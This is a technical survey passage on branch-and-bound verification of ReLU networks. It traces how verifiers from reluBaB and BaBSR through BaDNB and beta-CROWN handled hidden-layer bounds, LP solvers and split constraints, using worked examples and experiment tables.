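The method failed on larger networks. The 2020 paper adds two convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one with 4,804 ReLUs and a reduced one with 1,226. It first tests each verifier on easy properties, meaning those that a mixed-integer solver could settle within 100 seconds. With the same time limit, reluBaB solved none of them.

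This is unsurprising given how long the LPs take. On the reduced network, one LP takes about 0.17 seconds, so solving two for each ReLU would take roughly seven minutes, and reluBaB would run out of time before finishing its first node. On the full network, where an LP takes more than 2 seconds, it would take over five hours. These estimates are rough because the LPs for early layers are smaller, but no plausible reduction in the number of nodes could make up for the extra time.

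### Updating only some of the bounds

Bunel and colleagues concluded that the gain from a tighter relaxation is not linear in the number of hidden-layer bounds updated. A verifier can get much of the benefit by recomputing some bounds tightly and the rest with less computation. They recommended deciding case by case, based on network size, the number of inputs and how strongly the weights within a layer are correlated. To study the trade-off, they built two more verifiers, BaBSR and BaBSRL.

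| Verifier | Hidden-layer bounds after a split | LPs used for |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | Inherited from the root, unless a phase becomes fixed | Checking whether a counterexample is still possible |
| reluBaB | Recomputed with LPs in every layer | All hidden-layer bounds and the output bound |
| BaBSRL | Recomputed with LPs in one layer, cheaply in the others | One layer's bounds and the output bound |
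| BaBSR | Recomputed cheaply in every layer | The output bound |

TwinStream, a set of 81 small artificial problems, provides the clearest case for a middle course. Each network subtracts the outputs of two identical copies of a smaller network, so the result is always a fixed positive number. The property is obviously true, but a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately doesn't account for the copies cancelling. Among the verifiers that split ReLUs, the two with the tightest and loosest hidden-layer bounds, reluBaB and BaBSR, did worst. BaBSRL, whose bounds are in between, did better than both.

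This is because each neuron has a copy in the same layer, so when one is off, the other is too. Fast bounding methods miss this because fixing one neuron doesn't change the bounds they compute for others in its layer, whereas an LP that includes the split constraint can detect it. Solving LPs for one layer is enough to do so, but reluBaB also spends time solving them for every other layer. However, the weights are random, and the paper warns that such networks may not resemble trained ones.

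### How BaBSR processes a node

BaBSR was designed for convolutional networks, where solving LPs for the hidden-layer bounds is out of the question. It handles a subproblem as follows:

1. It takes the open subproblem with the lowest output bound and gives every unstable ReLU a score, using a single backward pass for all of them.
2. It splits the ReLU with the highest score.
3. It updates the hidden-layer bounds of each child by two cheap methods and keeps the better result.
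4. It solves one LP per child, with the split constraint included, to get the output bound.
5. It runs the real network on the input that minimises the LP, in case this is a counterexample.

The first of the two fast methods is interval arithmetic. The second, which Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018, is a backward pass much like CROWN's, except that the lower line of an unstable ReLU has the same slope as its upper line. Neither method uses split constraints to shrink the input box, so a split can change bounds only in later layers.

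It may seem odd to run both, since interval arithmetic is usually the looser method. In the second network, however, each turns out to be better at one end of the bounds on c:

| Subproblem | Interval arithmetic | Wong–Kolter | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | [−2.2, 1.8] | [−3.2, 0.8] | [−2.2, 0.8] |
| a ≤ 0 | [−2.2, −0.2] | [−3.2, −0.2] | [−2.2, −0.2] |
| a ≥ 0 | [−2.2, 1.8] | [−4.2, 0.8] | [−2.2, 0.8] |

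The backward pass gives the better upper bound because it reflects that a and b depend on the same inputs and can't both be 2. Interval arithmetic gives the better lower bound because it keeps every ReLU output at or above zero. In the half a ≥ 0, the interval lower bound corrects the −4.2 that plain CROWN also gave, with almost no extra computation.

The score in step 1 estimates how much the output bound would rise if the verifier split a given ReLU. Write s = u/(u − l) for the slope of the upper line, b for the neuron's bias, and ν for the coefficient that the backward pass assigns to the ReLU's output, with the sign chosen so that a positive ν means the upper line applies. The score is

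| min(s·ν·b, (s − 1)·ν·b) − ul/(u − l) · max(ν, 0) |.

The quantity −ul/(u − l) is the height of the upper line at z = 0, which is the error that fixing the phase removes. The first term is the change in the contribution of the neuron's bias, for the less favourable of the two phases.

At the root of the second network, c scores 0 and a and b score 4/15 each, so BaBSR splits on a or b first. If it splits on a, the score implies that the output bound will rise from −0.5 to −0.233 in both halves. In the half a ≥ 0, the bound actually stays at −0.5, because fixing a also changes coefficients further back. The score leaves out those changes because including them would require a separate pass for every candidate. BaBSR then splits on b and finishes in five nodes, the same number as with full recomputing by LP, but it solves one LP per node, where reluBaB could need seven.

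The score has known weaknesses. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting in a large convolutional layer with a small kernel often barely improves the output bound, so BaBSR ignores such a layer until the scores elsewhere become small. It then picks a ReLU at random, with a preference for the other layers. Since the score is computed from l and u, loose hidden-layer bounds also lead to worse choices of split, which Bunel and colleagues give as a reason why BaBSRL did better on TwinStream.

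### Cheap hidden-layer bounds and a tight output bound

BaBSR uses its loosest methods for the hidden-layer bounds, of which the reduced MNIST network has up to 2,452, and its tightest for the single output bound. The obvious reason is that tighter methods take more computation. De Palma and colleagues describe this division between hidden-layer and output bounds as typical.

*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) explains that the verifier uses hidden-layer bounds only to build the relaxation, while the output bound determines whether it can prune a subproblem. If the output bound is −0.01 when a tighter method would have given 0.01, the verifier has to create two more subproblems and may have to explore a whole subtree. An error of the same size in one hidden-layer bound slightly changes the size of one triangle in the relaxation and often has no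 effect on pruning.

Unlike the fast methods, the LP also enforces all the split constraints on the path at once and uses both lower sides of each triangle. But it can't tighten the triangles themselves, so in the half a ≤ 0 of the second network it can't close the node without the fast update of c.

### BaBSR on larger networks, and Neurify

On the two MNIST networks, Bunel and colleagues ran 1,200 properties on the reduced network and 1,000 on the full one, with a limit of one hour each. They compared BaBSR with MIPplanet, which passes the problem to Gurobi's mixed-integer solver, and gave both the same initial hidden-layer bounds. BaBSR was much faster on easy properties of the reduced network but slightly behind on the hardest ones, and it outperformed MIPplanet by a wide margin on the full network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable deep in the tree. On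 the full network, where fewer than 1,800 LPs can be solved in an hour, the search rarely gets that deep.

Bunel and colleagues attribute BaBSR's lead over Planet and Reluplex to its choice of splits and its early discovery of counterexamples. They suggest that when computing time is short, a good branching strategy may help more than a tighter relaxation. Updating hidden-layer bounds was not the main reason for BaBSR's success. Neurify, a verifier from 2018, chooses ReLU splits by gradient scores and calls an LP solver for its bounds. Lu and Kumar report that it also updates hidden-layer bounds on each new subproblem, yet it timed out on every easy MNIST property, as did Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB.

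Once hidden-layer bounds were quick to compute, the single LP for the output became the slowest part of each node. The paper called for LP solvers that exploit the structure of neural networks, and suggested that GPUs might make tight hidden-layer bounds practical. Verifiers moved to GPUs over the next two years, but several used the extra speed to process more subproblems and stopped updating hidden-layer bounds after the root.

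## 2020 to 2021: computing hidden-layer bounds once, at the root

GPUs do little to speed up LP solvers, so moving branch and bound to GPUs meant replacing the LP solver. In 2020, De Palma and colleagues replaced it with a dual method for bounding the output, while Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fast and Complete*, used CROWN with tuned slopes. Both methods use the same matrix operations as network training, so a GPU can bound hundreds of subproblems at once. Computing output bounds became so fast that even BaBSR's fast hidden-layer updates took up a large share of the time at each node. BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), the verifier that De Palma and colleagues built, did not update hidden-layer bounds after the root.

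### From the LP solver to a dual method

The dual method works on the same triangle relaxation as BaBSR's LP but approaches its minimum from below. It cuts the network into pieces, roughly one per layer, and makes two copies, z_A and z_B, of each value z that two pieces share. It drops the LP's requirement that the copies be equal and adds a term ρ(z_B − z_A) to the function it minimises, where ρ is a multiplier. The term is zero when the copies agree, so the LP's solution is still allowed and the new minimum can't be higher than the LP's. Any choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid lower bound, and the verifier can stop improving them at any step.

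Once the multipliers are fixed, each piece is easy to solve. For an unstable neuron, the minimum lies at one of the triangle's corners, so the method only has to compare three values. It then adjusts the multipliers to bring the copies closer together and repeats. A child starts from its parent's multipliers, which saves many of these steps. But the hidden-layer bounds determine the corners, so no choice of multipliers can correct a triangle that is too large.

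De Palma and colleagues first replaced Gurobi with this method in BaBSR and left the rest unchanged. On Base, the smallest of their three main test networks, the LP version averaged 7,014 subproblems and 1,352 seconds per property. The dual version averaged 166,478 subproblems but took only 809 seconds. It processed about 206 subproblems per second, compared with 5 for the LP version. Part of this gain comes from the hardware, since Gurobi ran on six processor cores and the dual method on a GPU.

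Taking the output bound from single passes of CROWN and the Wong–Kolter method raised the rate to 300 nodes per second. However, 66 of the 100 properties timed out, compared with 20 for the dual method, because the single-pass bounds were too loose to close enough nodes.

### Why cheap updates became expensive

If n_k is the number of neurons in layer k and there are D hidden layers, a split in the first layer can change

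2n₂ + 2n₃ + … + 2n_D

hidden-layer bounds. This is the worst case for BaBSR, which updates all of them, and De Palma and colleagues put it in the thousands for medium-sized convolutional networks. The layer sizes of their three networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, give the exact numbers. The times below are average running times divided by average numbers of subproblems.

| Network | Hidden layers | ReLUs | Bounds after a first-layer split | Time per node, LP | Time per node, dual method with CROWN updates | Time per node, dual method without updates |
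|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 3,172 | 2,248 | 193 ms | 6.8 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Wide | 3 | 6,244 | 4,296 | 452 ms | 15.8 ms | 5.2 ms |
| Deep | 5 | 6,756 | 9,416 | 923 ms | 36.6 ms | 21.4 ms |

The last two columns differ by 3.4, 10.5 and 15.3 milliseconds, which is roughly what the hidden-layer updates take. Next to an LP that is about 2 per cent of a node's time, so a verifier has little reason to skip them. With the dual method, the same updates account for between 42 and 67 per cent of the time. (The LP runs used BaBSR's own splitting rule and looser updates, so the 2 per cent is only approximate.)

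The effect also appeared when De Palma and colleagues changed how BaBSR scores its splits. On Deep, the modified score reduced the average number of subproblems from 15,443 to 13,573, but the average time rose from 234 to 256 seconds. They explain that the new score tended to put splits in earlier layers, where each split requires computing more hidden-layer bounds.

### What BaDNB computes at the root

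BaDNB computes hidden-layer bounds once, before the first split, and keeps the tighter of the CROWN and Wong–Kolter bounds in each layer. Every subproblem inherits these bounds.

De Palma and colleagues considered computing the hidden-layer bounds with their dual method too, but concluded that this would be the bottleneck at every node. They ran even the much faster CROWN only at the root, so that the search could visit as many nodes as possible in a given time. They acknowledged that this made the bounds looser and justified the choice with experiments.

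The experiment keeps the output method and the splitting rule fixed and varies only the hidden-layer bounds. Each network has 100 robustness properties with a one-hour limit per property, and a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds.

| Network | Hidden-layer bounds | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Interval arithmetic and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 526.8 s | 94,959 | 11% |
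| Base | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 384.6 s | 56,824 | 7% |
| Base | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, root only | 329.5 s | 97,219 | 7% |
| Wide | Interval arithmetic and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 245.7 s | 21,429 | 6% |
| Wide | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 248.2 s | 15,750 | 6% |
| Wide | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, root only | 230.3 s | 43,953 | 6% |
| Deep | Interval arithmetic and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 31.5 s | 1,704 | 0% |
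| Deep | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 18.0 s | 490 | 0% |
| Deep | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, root only | 11.4 s | 534 | 0% |

Computing the bounds only at the root was fastest on all three networks. It reduced the average time by 14 per cent on Base, 7 per cent on Wide and 36 per cent on Deep compared with running the same two methods after every split. The paper also states that replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN in the updates saved time on all three networks, but its figures show a slight increase on Wide.

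On Deep, CROWN bounds computed once at the root led to less than a third as many subproblems as BaBSR's looser bounds, which were recomputed at every node. The bounding method therefore mattered more there than whether the bounds were up to date.

### Reading the averages

Because the averages for Base and Wide include timeouts, the savings of 14 and 7 per cent are much smaller than the savings on properties that the verifier could solve. On Base, seven properties timed out with either approach, and they contribute 252 seconds to both averages. Without them, the average time per property falls from 143 seconds with updates to 83 with root bounds. On Wide, the average without timeouts falls from 34 to 15 seconds.

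The subproblem counts have the opposite bias. A search that runs for the full hour visits more nodes when each node takes less time, regardless of how large a tree the proof needs. On Wide, the root-only version processes about 191 nodes per second, or 687,000 in an hour, so its six timeouts account for roughly 41,000 of the 43,953 subproblems in the average. If the node rate is similar in short and long searches, freezing the bounds enlarged the completed trees by about a third on Wide and a sixth on Base, far less than the factors of 2.8 and 1.7 in the raw averages. On Deep, where every search finished, the increase was 9 per cent.

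For comparison with these increases, the break-even factor r is 2.0 on Base, 3.0 on Wide and 1.7 on Deep. These values are far below the 401 in the earlier worked count, mainly because the output bound here takes many optimisation steps, but the reduction in tree size was even smaller.

### Looser bounds against more nodes per second

The objection to freezing hidden-layer bounds is that it leaves them looser at every node below the root, and the loss grows with depth. A node 20 splits down has 20 neurons whose phases are known, but the frozen bounds in later layers were computed without this information. BaDNB also uses these bounds to choose its splits, so freezing them may lead to worse splits.

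Freezing the hidden-layer bounds at the root lets the verifier process two or three times as many nodes in the same time, which is enough to search a full binary tree one or about one and a half levels deeper. Freezing is therefore faster as long as the looser bounds delay pruning by fewer levels than that, as was apparently the case on the properties the verifier solved.

The evidence is weaker for harder properties. Freezing the bounds did not reduce timeouts on Base or Wide, even though the verifier visited two to three times as many nodes per hour. It is unknown how large the unfinished trees would have become under either approach, but they may be the deep trees in which frozen bounds are most harmful.

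BaDNB can also use the time it saves to tighten the output bound. The experiment above uses a fixed number of optimisation steps, while the finished verifier increases the number during the search. On Wide, this reduced the average number of subproblems from 43,953 to 11,259 and the average time from 230 to 166 seconds. The version with hidden-layer updates needed more subproblems than this. Two more properties also finished within the hour.

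However, longer output optimisation also weakens the case for freezing. A node on Wide now takes about 14.7 milliseconds instead of 5.2. If a hidden-layer update still takes 10.5 milliseconds, r falls from 3.0 to 1.7, so updating needs to remove fewer nodes to be worthwhile. De Palma and colleagues don't report a run that combines updates with the longer optimisation, so their experiment doesn't show that freezing is better in BaDNB's final form.

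The three networks are also small and similar. All are convolutional and were trained with the same robust method, and a split in Base or Wide can affect at most two later layers. The properties come from a benchmark by Lu and Kumar, who chose the size of each perturbation so that the problem would be neither too easy nor too hard for BaBSR. All the runs used one output method, one splitting rule and one type of GPU, an Nvidia Titan Xp. The ratio of the time for an output bound to the time for an update could differ on other hardware.

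De Palma and colleagues also tested BaDNB on two larger networks, with about 16,600 and 49,400 activations. It averaged 211 and 667 seconds per property, compared with 842 and 1,249 for BaBSR with the dual method. But BaDNB also had a better splitting rule and adjusted its output optimisation, so these results don't show how much freezing the hidden-layer bounds contributed.

The experiment compares updating at every node with updating at none. A verifier could also update only near the root, or only the neurons whose triangle relaxations loosen the output bound most. De Palma and colleagues expected further gains from applying their dual method selectively to hidden-layer bounds, but did not try this. They also did not test updates that use split constraints, since neither CROWN nor the Wong–Kolter method uses them. In 2022, Ferrari and colleagues went back to recomputing the bounds, with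 a procedure that includes these constraints.

### Tuned slopes in Fast and Complete

Xu and colleagues replaced the LP with CROWN itself, which is about 100 times faster than an LP verifier, according to a poster for the paper. To make the bounds tight enough, they tune the slope of every unstable neuron's lower line by projected gradient ascent. Each step moves the slopes in the direction that raises the output bound, then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. The verifier takes 100 steps at the root and 10 at each later node, and stops early if the bound becomes positive or stops improving.

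The slopes also affect the hidden-layer bounds. In the first small network, the lower bound on z₃ was −1 with slope 0 and −4 with slope 1. The output bound at the root is −0.8 either way, but if the half with z₁ ≤ 0 inherits the bounds on z₃, its output bound is 0.7 with the tighter ones and 0.06 with the looser ones. Extra work on hidden-layer bounds at the root can therefore give tighter output bounds later in the search, particularly if the verifier never updates the hidden-layer bounds.

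An LP can't make this kind of improvement while it is being solved, because it needs fixed values for l and u. Treating them as variables would make the triangle's upper side non-linear. Xu and colleagues plot an example in which an LP built on untuned hidden-layer bounds is at first much tighter than CROWN, but CROWN becomes tighter as the slopes improve. A new LP built on the improved hidden-layer bounds is slightly tighter than CROWN again, which shows that the first LP was looser because of its hidden-layer bounds.

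After a split, the verifier in *Fast and Complete* fixes the split neuron's phase and runs the tuned version of CROWN on both children. It is less clear whether this also recomputes the other hidden-layer bounds. The algorithm calls the same procedure as at the root, and the description of that procedure includes hidden-layer bounds that change with the slopes. Taken literally, this means the verifier recomputes them, and the paper never says that it freezes them at the root. *Fast and Complete* is therefore good evidence for replacing the LP with bound propagation, but not for BaDNB's approach of no longer updating hidden-layer bounds after splits.

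Its experiments also separate the effects of speed and tighter bounds. On Deep, BaBSR averaged 2,855 seconds per property. Untuned CROWN with batched subproblems took 2,999 seconds, tuned CROWN without batching took 287, and tuned CROWN with batching took 82. As in the single-pass runs of De Palma and colleagues, visiting more nodes helped only when the output bounds were tight enough to close them.

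### Contradictory splits still need an LP

Tuning the slopes doesn't make CROWN use split constraints, so it still can't recognise an empty subproblem. Xu and colleagues give an example with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs that both receive x:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always zero, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both ReLUs gives four subproblems. When both are on or both are off, CROWN computes the correct bound of zero. The other two subproblems contain no inputs, because they require x to be negative for one ReLU and non-negative for the other. But CROWN still minimises over the whole interval. With the first ReLU off and the second on, f becomes −x and the bound is −1. The opposite case also gives −1, so the property stays unproved.

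Recomputing hidden-layer bounds with CROWN wouldn't detect the contradiction here, because both ReLUs are in the same layer. An LP does detect it, since it includes both inequalities on x. Xu and colleagues prove that the search is complete if an LP identifies every empty subproblem in which no neuron is left to split.

To keep LP calls rare, the verifier waits until 12,000 subproblems are open, a limit set by GPU memory. It then solves LPs for them using the hidden-layer bounds from tuned CROWN. If an LP closes a subproblem, the verifier also solves one for the parent. If that closes the parent, the verifier can discard all the parent's descendants.

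The dual method in BaDNB avoids this gap in its output bound because it keeps each split neuron's value within its new range. On an empty subproblem, the lower bound can grow without limit. In one set of runs, De Palma and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the relaxed output and discarded a subproblem when the lower bound exceeded it. This made the trees modestly smaller but slightly increased running time. However, the dual method needs many steps to reach a tight bound, and BaDNB doesn't use it for hidden-layer bounds.

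## 2021: split constraints inside bound propagation with β-CROWN

CROWN ignores split constraints even when a verifier tunes its slopes, so *Fast and Complete* still needed an LP solver to detect contradictory splits. In 2021, Wang and colleagues removed that need with β-CROWN, which gives each split constraint its own multiplier in the backward pass. These multipliers can also tighten hidden-layer bounds when a verifier recomputes them after a split, but Wang and colleagues used the multipliers only for the output bound in their experiments.

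### One constraint, one multiplier

In the a ≥ 0 half of the second small network, plain CROWN gave c ≥ −4.2, and subtracting βa from the linear lower bound with β = 1 restored the root's bound of −2.2. The subtraction is safe because it raises the linear lower bound only on inputs with a < 0, which the split has excluded.

Since a = x₁ + x₂, the inequality for a general β ≥ 0 is c ≥ (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂) − 2.2, and the minimum of its right-hand side over the box is

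g(β) = −2.2 − 2|1 − β|.

| β | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on c | −4.2 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.2 | −4.2 |

The bound is the same as CROWN's at β = 0 and is tightest at β = 1, where it equals the true minimum of c. Larger values of β give looser bounds because they penalise inputs that the subproblem contains, but these bounds are still valid.

For the half where a ≤ 0, β-CROWN reverses the sign and adds βa, which is again zero or negative on every input that satisfies the constraint.

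### The general derivation

For a network with L layers of weights, write z⁽ⁱ⁾ for the values entering the ReLUs of layer i and h⁽ⁱ⁾ for their outputs. The sign rule goes into a diagonal matrix S⁽ⁱ⁾ with one entry per neuron:

- −1 if the path to this subproblem requires z ≥ 0
- +1 if it requires z ≤ 0
- 0 if the verifier has not split the neuron

The vector β⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the multipliers, none of them negative. The derivation works backward from the output, as CROWN does.

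1. The output is f = A h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + constant, where A is the last row of weights. CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper or lower line and every other ReLU, including the split ones, with its exact linear piece. This gives f ≥ A D z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + constant, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes.
2. Now add βᵀS z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. Suppose an adversary could choose β after seeing the input, so as to make the sum as large as possible. If the input satisfies the split constraints, the adversary's best choice leaves the sum unchanged. If the input violates one, the adversary can make the sum infinite. Minimising over x after this maximisation over β therefore enforces the constraints exactly.
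3. Exchange the two operations, so that the verifier fixes β first and then minimises over x. The result can't be higher than before, because a minimum of maxima is never below the corresponding maximum of minima. The exchange may lose some tightness but keeps the bound valid, and the inner problem no longer contains this layer's split constraints.
4. Substitute z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W h⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ + bias. The coefficients of h⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ are (A D + βᵀS) W, and they take the place of A in the next round.

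Steps 1 to 4 repeat until only the input remains. β-CROWN differs from CROWN only in the term βᵀS in each ReLU layer, so adding one vector per layer turns an implementation of CROWN into β-CROWN.

At the input, the bound has the form (w + Pβ)·x + q·β + k. Here w and k are the coefficients and constant that CROWN would have found, and P and q record how each multiplier changes them. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, concretising gives

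g(β) = (w + Pβ)·x₀ − ε‖w + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + k,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With the ReLU lines fixed, this is a linear function minus a sum of absolute values, so it is concave, like the tent in the table above. Gradient ascent can't get stuck on a lower peak, because a concave function has none. After each step the verifier resets any negative multiplier to zero.

Since every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, the verifier can stop optimizing at any point. Wang and colleagues take 20 optimization steps and tune the slopes α along with the multipliers β. For a fixed β, a pass takes the same order of computation as a CROWN pass.

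### Contradictory splits without an LP

The multipliers also handle the example for which Xu and colleagues needed an LP, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). With the first ReLU off and the second on, f = −x. β-CROWN adds β₁x for the constraint x ≤ 0 and subtracts β₂x for x ≥ 0, which gives f ≥ (β₁ − β₂ − 1)x. Setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 makes the bound zero, so f ≥ 0. The opposite assignment works the same way.

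The bound stops at zero here because x = 0 still satisfies both inequalities. When no input satisfies them, it has no ceiling. One node in the second small network requires c ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, although a ≤ 0 forces c to be at most −0.2. With c on, f = 0.3 − c, and a multiplier β on the constraint c ≥ 0 gives

f ≥ 0.3 − (1 + β)c ≥ 0.5 + 0.2β.

The bound grows without limit as β grows. In any linear program whose constraints contradict each other, if some multipliers give a finite bound, others give arbitrarily high bounds. The verifier prunes such a node as soon as the bound is positive, so it doesn't have to establish that the node is empty.

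Twenty steps may not be enough to close an empty node, in which case the verifier splits it again. This wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no relaxed ReLU is left and only β remains to tune. Since g is concave, a search with carefully chosen step sizes will reach the optimum or show that there is none. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete without an LP solver. They add that most real searches finish or time out long before they reach a node where every unstable neuron has been split.

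### Exactly as tight as the LP

How tight is the output bound if the tuning succeeds? Corollary 3.2.1 of Wang and colleagues gives the answer for fixed hidden-layer bounds:

max g(α, β) over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0 = the optimum of the LP,

where the LP has a triangle for every unstable neuron and includes all the split constraints.

This is because an LP has a dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to every constraint and has the same optimum. The β's are the multipliers for the split constraints. The slopes come from the two lower sides of each triangle, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. If these have multipliers μ and γ, their weighted average is the single inequality h ≥ αz with α = γ/(μ + γ). Choosing CROWN's slope therefore means choosing how to weight the two sides, so CROWN's bound is no looser for using only one line.

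The first small network shows the limit. Its half z₁ ≤ 0 inherits the bounds [−1, 3] for z₃, and CROWN's backward pass ends at f ≥ 1.45 − 0.375(x₁ − x₂). The split constraint is 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so β-CROWN adds β(2x₁ + x₂). Concretising gives

g(β) = 1.45 − |2β − 0.375| − (0.375 + β).

This is 0.7 at β = 0 and peaks at β = 0.1875 with a value of 0.89, the same as the LP's. No choice of multipliers can go higher, because the line for h₃ still runs up to the root's value of 3. Recomputing z₃ with plain CROWN gave 1.2 without using the split constraint as an inequality. β-CROWN can therefore make full use of the constraints in the output bound and still miss much of the gain from recomputing.

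### Multipliers for hidden neurons

The derivation also holds when f is not the network's output. In Section 3.3, Wang and colleagues replace f with a hidden neuron's value z to get its lower bound l, and with −z to get its upper bound u. Each bound has its own slopes α′ and multipliers β′, separate from those for the output.

In the half z₁ ≤ 0, the pass for the upper bound on z₃ ends at z₃ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at most 1. Subtracting β′(2x₁ + x₂) with β′ = 0.25 lowers the maximum to 0.75. This flattens the line for h₃, and the output bound, with its own multiplier retuned, rises to 1.45.

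| Half z₁ ≤ 0 of the first network | Upper bound on z₂ | Upper bound on z₃ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited bounds, CROWN | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Inherited bounds, β-CROWN or LP | 2 | 3 | 0.89 |
| z₃ recomputed, CROWN throughout | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| z₃ recomputed, β-CROWN throughout | 2 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| z₂ and z₃ recomputed on the smaller box | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Recomputing z₃ gains 0.5 with CROWN and 0.56 with β-CROWN. In this example, at least, enforcing the split constraint doesn't make recomputing less useful.

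The value of 1.45 falls short of 1.7 because the bounds on z₂ haven't changed. The backward pass adds a multiplier when it crosses the ReLU layer that contains the split. The pass for z₂ starts in the first hidden layer and goes straight to the input, so it never crosses the ReLU layer containing the split on z₁. In general, the bounds of layer i can use only splits in earlier layers. In 2022, Ferrari and colleagues extended recomputing to constraints from other layers.

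Wang and colleagues propose tuning all the hidden-layer bounds together with the output bound, rather than tuning each one separately. The output bound depends on l and u, which depend on α′ and β′, so a gradient step can adjust α′ and β′ to raise the output bound. This joint problem is no longer concave, so the ascent may stop at a local maximum that isn't global, but the bound is still valid there.

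Joint tuning lets β-CROWN beat the corollary's LP because that LP must take l and u as given. The advantage comes entirely from better hidden-layer bounds. An LP rebuilt with z₃ ≤ 0.75 would also return 1.45, and reluBaB had already obtained such bounds in 2017 by solving LPs for every hidden neuron.

The difficulty is the number of slopes, which grows as O(L²d²) in a network with L layers of width d. Sharing slopes within each layer reduces this to O(L²d). *Fast and Complete* uses the same slopes for all hidden-layer bounds and the output, which reduces it further to O(Ld). The 100-wide network then has 500 slopes, compared with the earlier counts of 200,000 without sharing and 2,000 with sharing within each layer.

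The multipliers add little to this. Without sharing, ten splits in the first layer would give each of the 800 bounds in later layers its own ten β′ values, or 8,000 in all.

### What the experiments recomputed

Wang and colleagues computed the hidden-layer bounds once, at the root. After a split, only the split neuron's own bounds change. This differs from the published algorithm, which calls one bounding routine at the root and again for each new batch of subproblems, and tunes the hidden-layer bounds every time. They explain in the appendix that their code supports computing these bounds in every iteration, but that they found it "too costly".

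They accept looser bounds because the verifier can then explore more nodes, a tradeoff they found beneficial for most models. They cite a similar finding by De Palma and colleagues but report no run of their own that recomputes the bounds after splits.

The root has no splits, so it has no β′. The multipliers for hidden neurons are therefore part of the method, but the published results don't use them. Likewise, the claim that joint tuning beats an LP with split constraints was tested only at the root, before any split.

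β-CROWN does not recompute hidden-layer bounds after splits, probably because joint tuning at every node would make the factor r too large. For the 100-wide network discussed earlier, r would be 401.

Spending more time on bounds is easier to justify at the root, because the verifier computes them once and every node inherits them. For four small fully connected networks on MNIST, Wang and colleagues spent 80 per cent of the time budget computing some of the hidden-layer bounds with a mixed-integer solver before the search began. They found this beneficial, but they don't give the results without it.

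An ablation on the three CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section measures how much tighter root bounds help. It compares verification with and without joint tuning of the hidden-layer bounds. In both cases, the verifier tunes α and β for the output and has a limit of one hour per property.

| Network | Joint tuning of hidden-layer bounds | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
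| Base | Off | 139.8 s | 133,346 | 3% |
| Base | On | 118.2 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | Off | 91.0 s | 73,713 | 2% |
| Wide | On | 78.3 s | 116,913 | 2% |
| Deep | Off | 5.2 s | 100 | 0% |
| Deep | On | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

Joint tuning shortened the average time by about 15 per cent on Base and Wide. As in BaDNB's experiments, the effect is much larger when timeouts are excluded. Assuming each timeout was counted as a full hour, the average over the solved properties fell from about 33 to 11 seconds on Base and from 19 to 6 on Wide. The subproblem counts rose, but they come mostly from unfinished searches, so they are a poor measure of the size of a completed tree.

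Every search on Deep finished, so the node counts there are meaningful. Tighter root bounds made the tree 2.4 times smaller, but the average time rose by half a second. Wang and colleagues explain that Deep is so easy to verify that looser bounds are more efficient. With a tree of only 100 nodes, shrinking it saves less time than tuning the hidden-layer bounds takes, even when the verifier tunes them only once.

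On some measures, the multipliers for the output bound improve results more than joint tuning does. With joint tuning off, adding β to a verifier that already tuned α reduced timeouts on Base from 6 to 3 per cent and the average tree on Deep from 260 to 100 subproblems.

### Root bounds without a search

Another test uses the same output method, an LP, with three different sets of hidden-layer bounds. It counts how many of 200 images the LP can prove robust with each set, without any splitting. The table shows results for three of the seven networks.

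| Method | Hidden-layer bounds | CNN-A-Adv, MNIST | CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10 | CNN-A-Mix, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | Wong–Kolter | 0.5% | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| LP | CROWN | 3.5% | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| LP | Jointly tuned CROWN | 14.0% | 21.5% | 25.0% |
| CROWN with tuned slopes | Jointly tuned CROWN | 14.0% | 21.5% | 25.0% |
| Branch and bound, β off | Tuned at the root | 66.0% | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Branch and bound, β on | Tuned at the root | 70.5% | 46.5% | 41.5% |

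On the MNIST network, better hidden-layer bounds raise the LP's score from 0.5 to 14 per cent. CROWN with tuned slopes also reaches 14 per cent, four times the score of an LP that uses untuned CROWN bounds. It takes 2.7 seconds per image, while the LPs take 16 to 40. Joint tuning beats an LP with fixed hidden-layer bounds on this network, but on CNN-B-Adv it adds nothing to what CROWN already provides.

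When both methods use the jointly tuned bounds, the LP verifies no more images than CROWN on any of the seven networks. This is consistent with the corollary that CROWN with well-tuned slopes does as well as an LP when there are no splits.

Branch and bound adds far more than any of these refinements, even though it keeps the root's hidden-layer bounds throughout, but it also gets more time, up to three minutes per image.

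### The CIFAR-10 results of 2021

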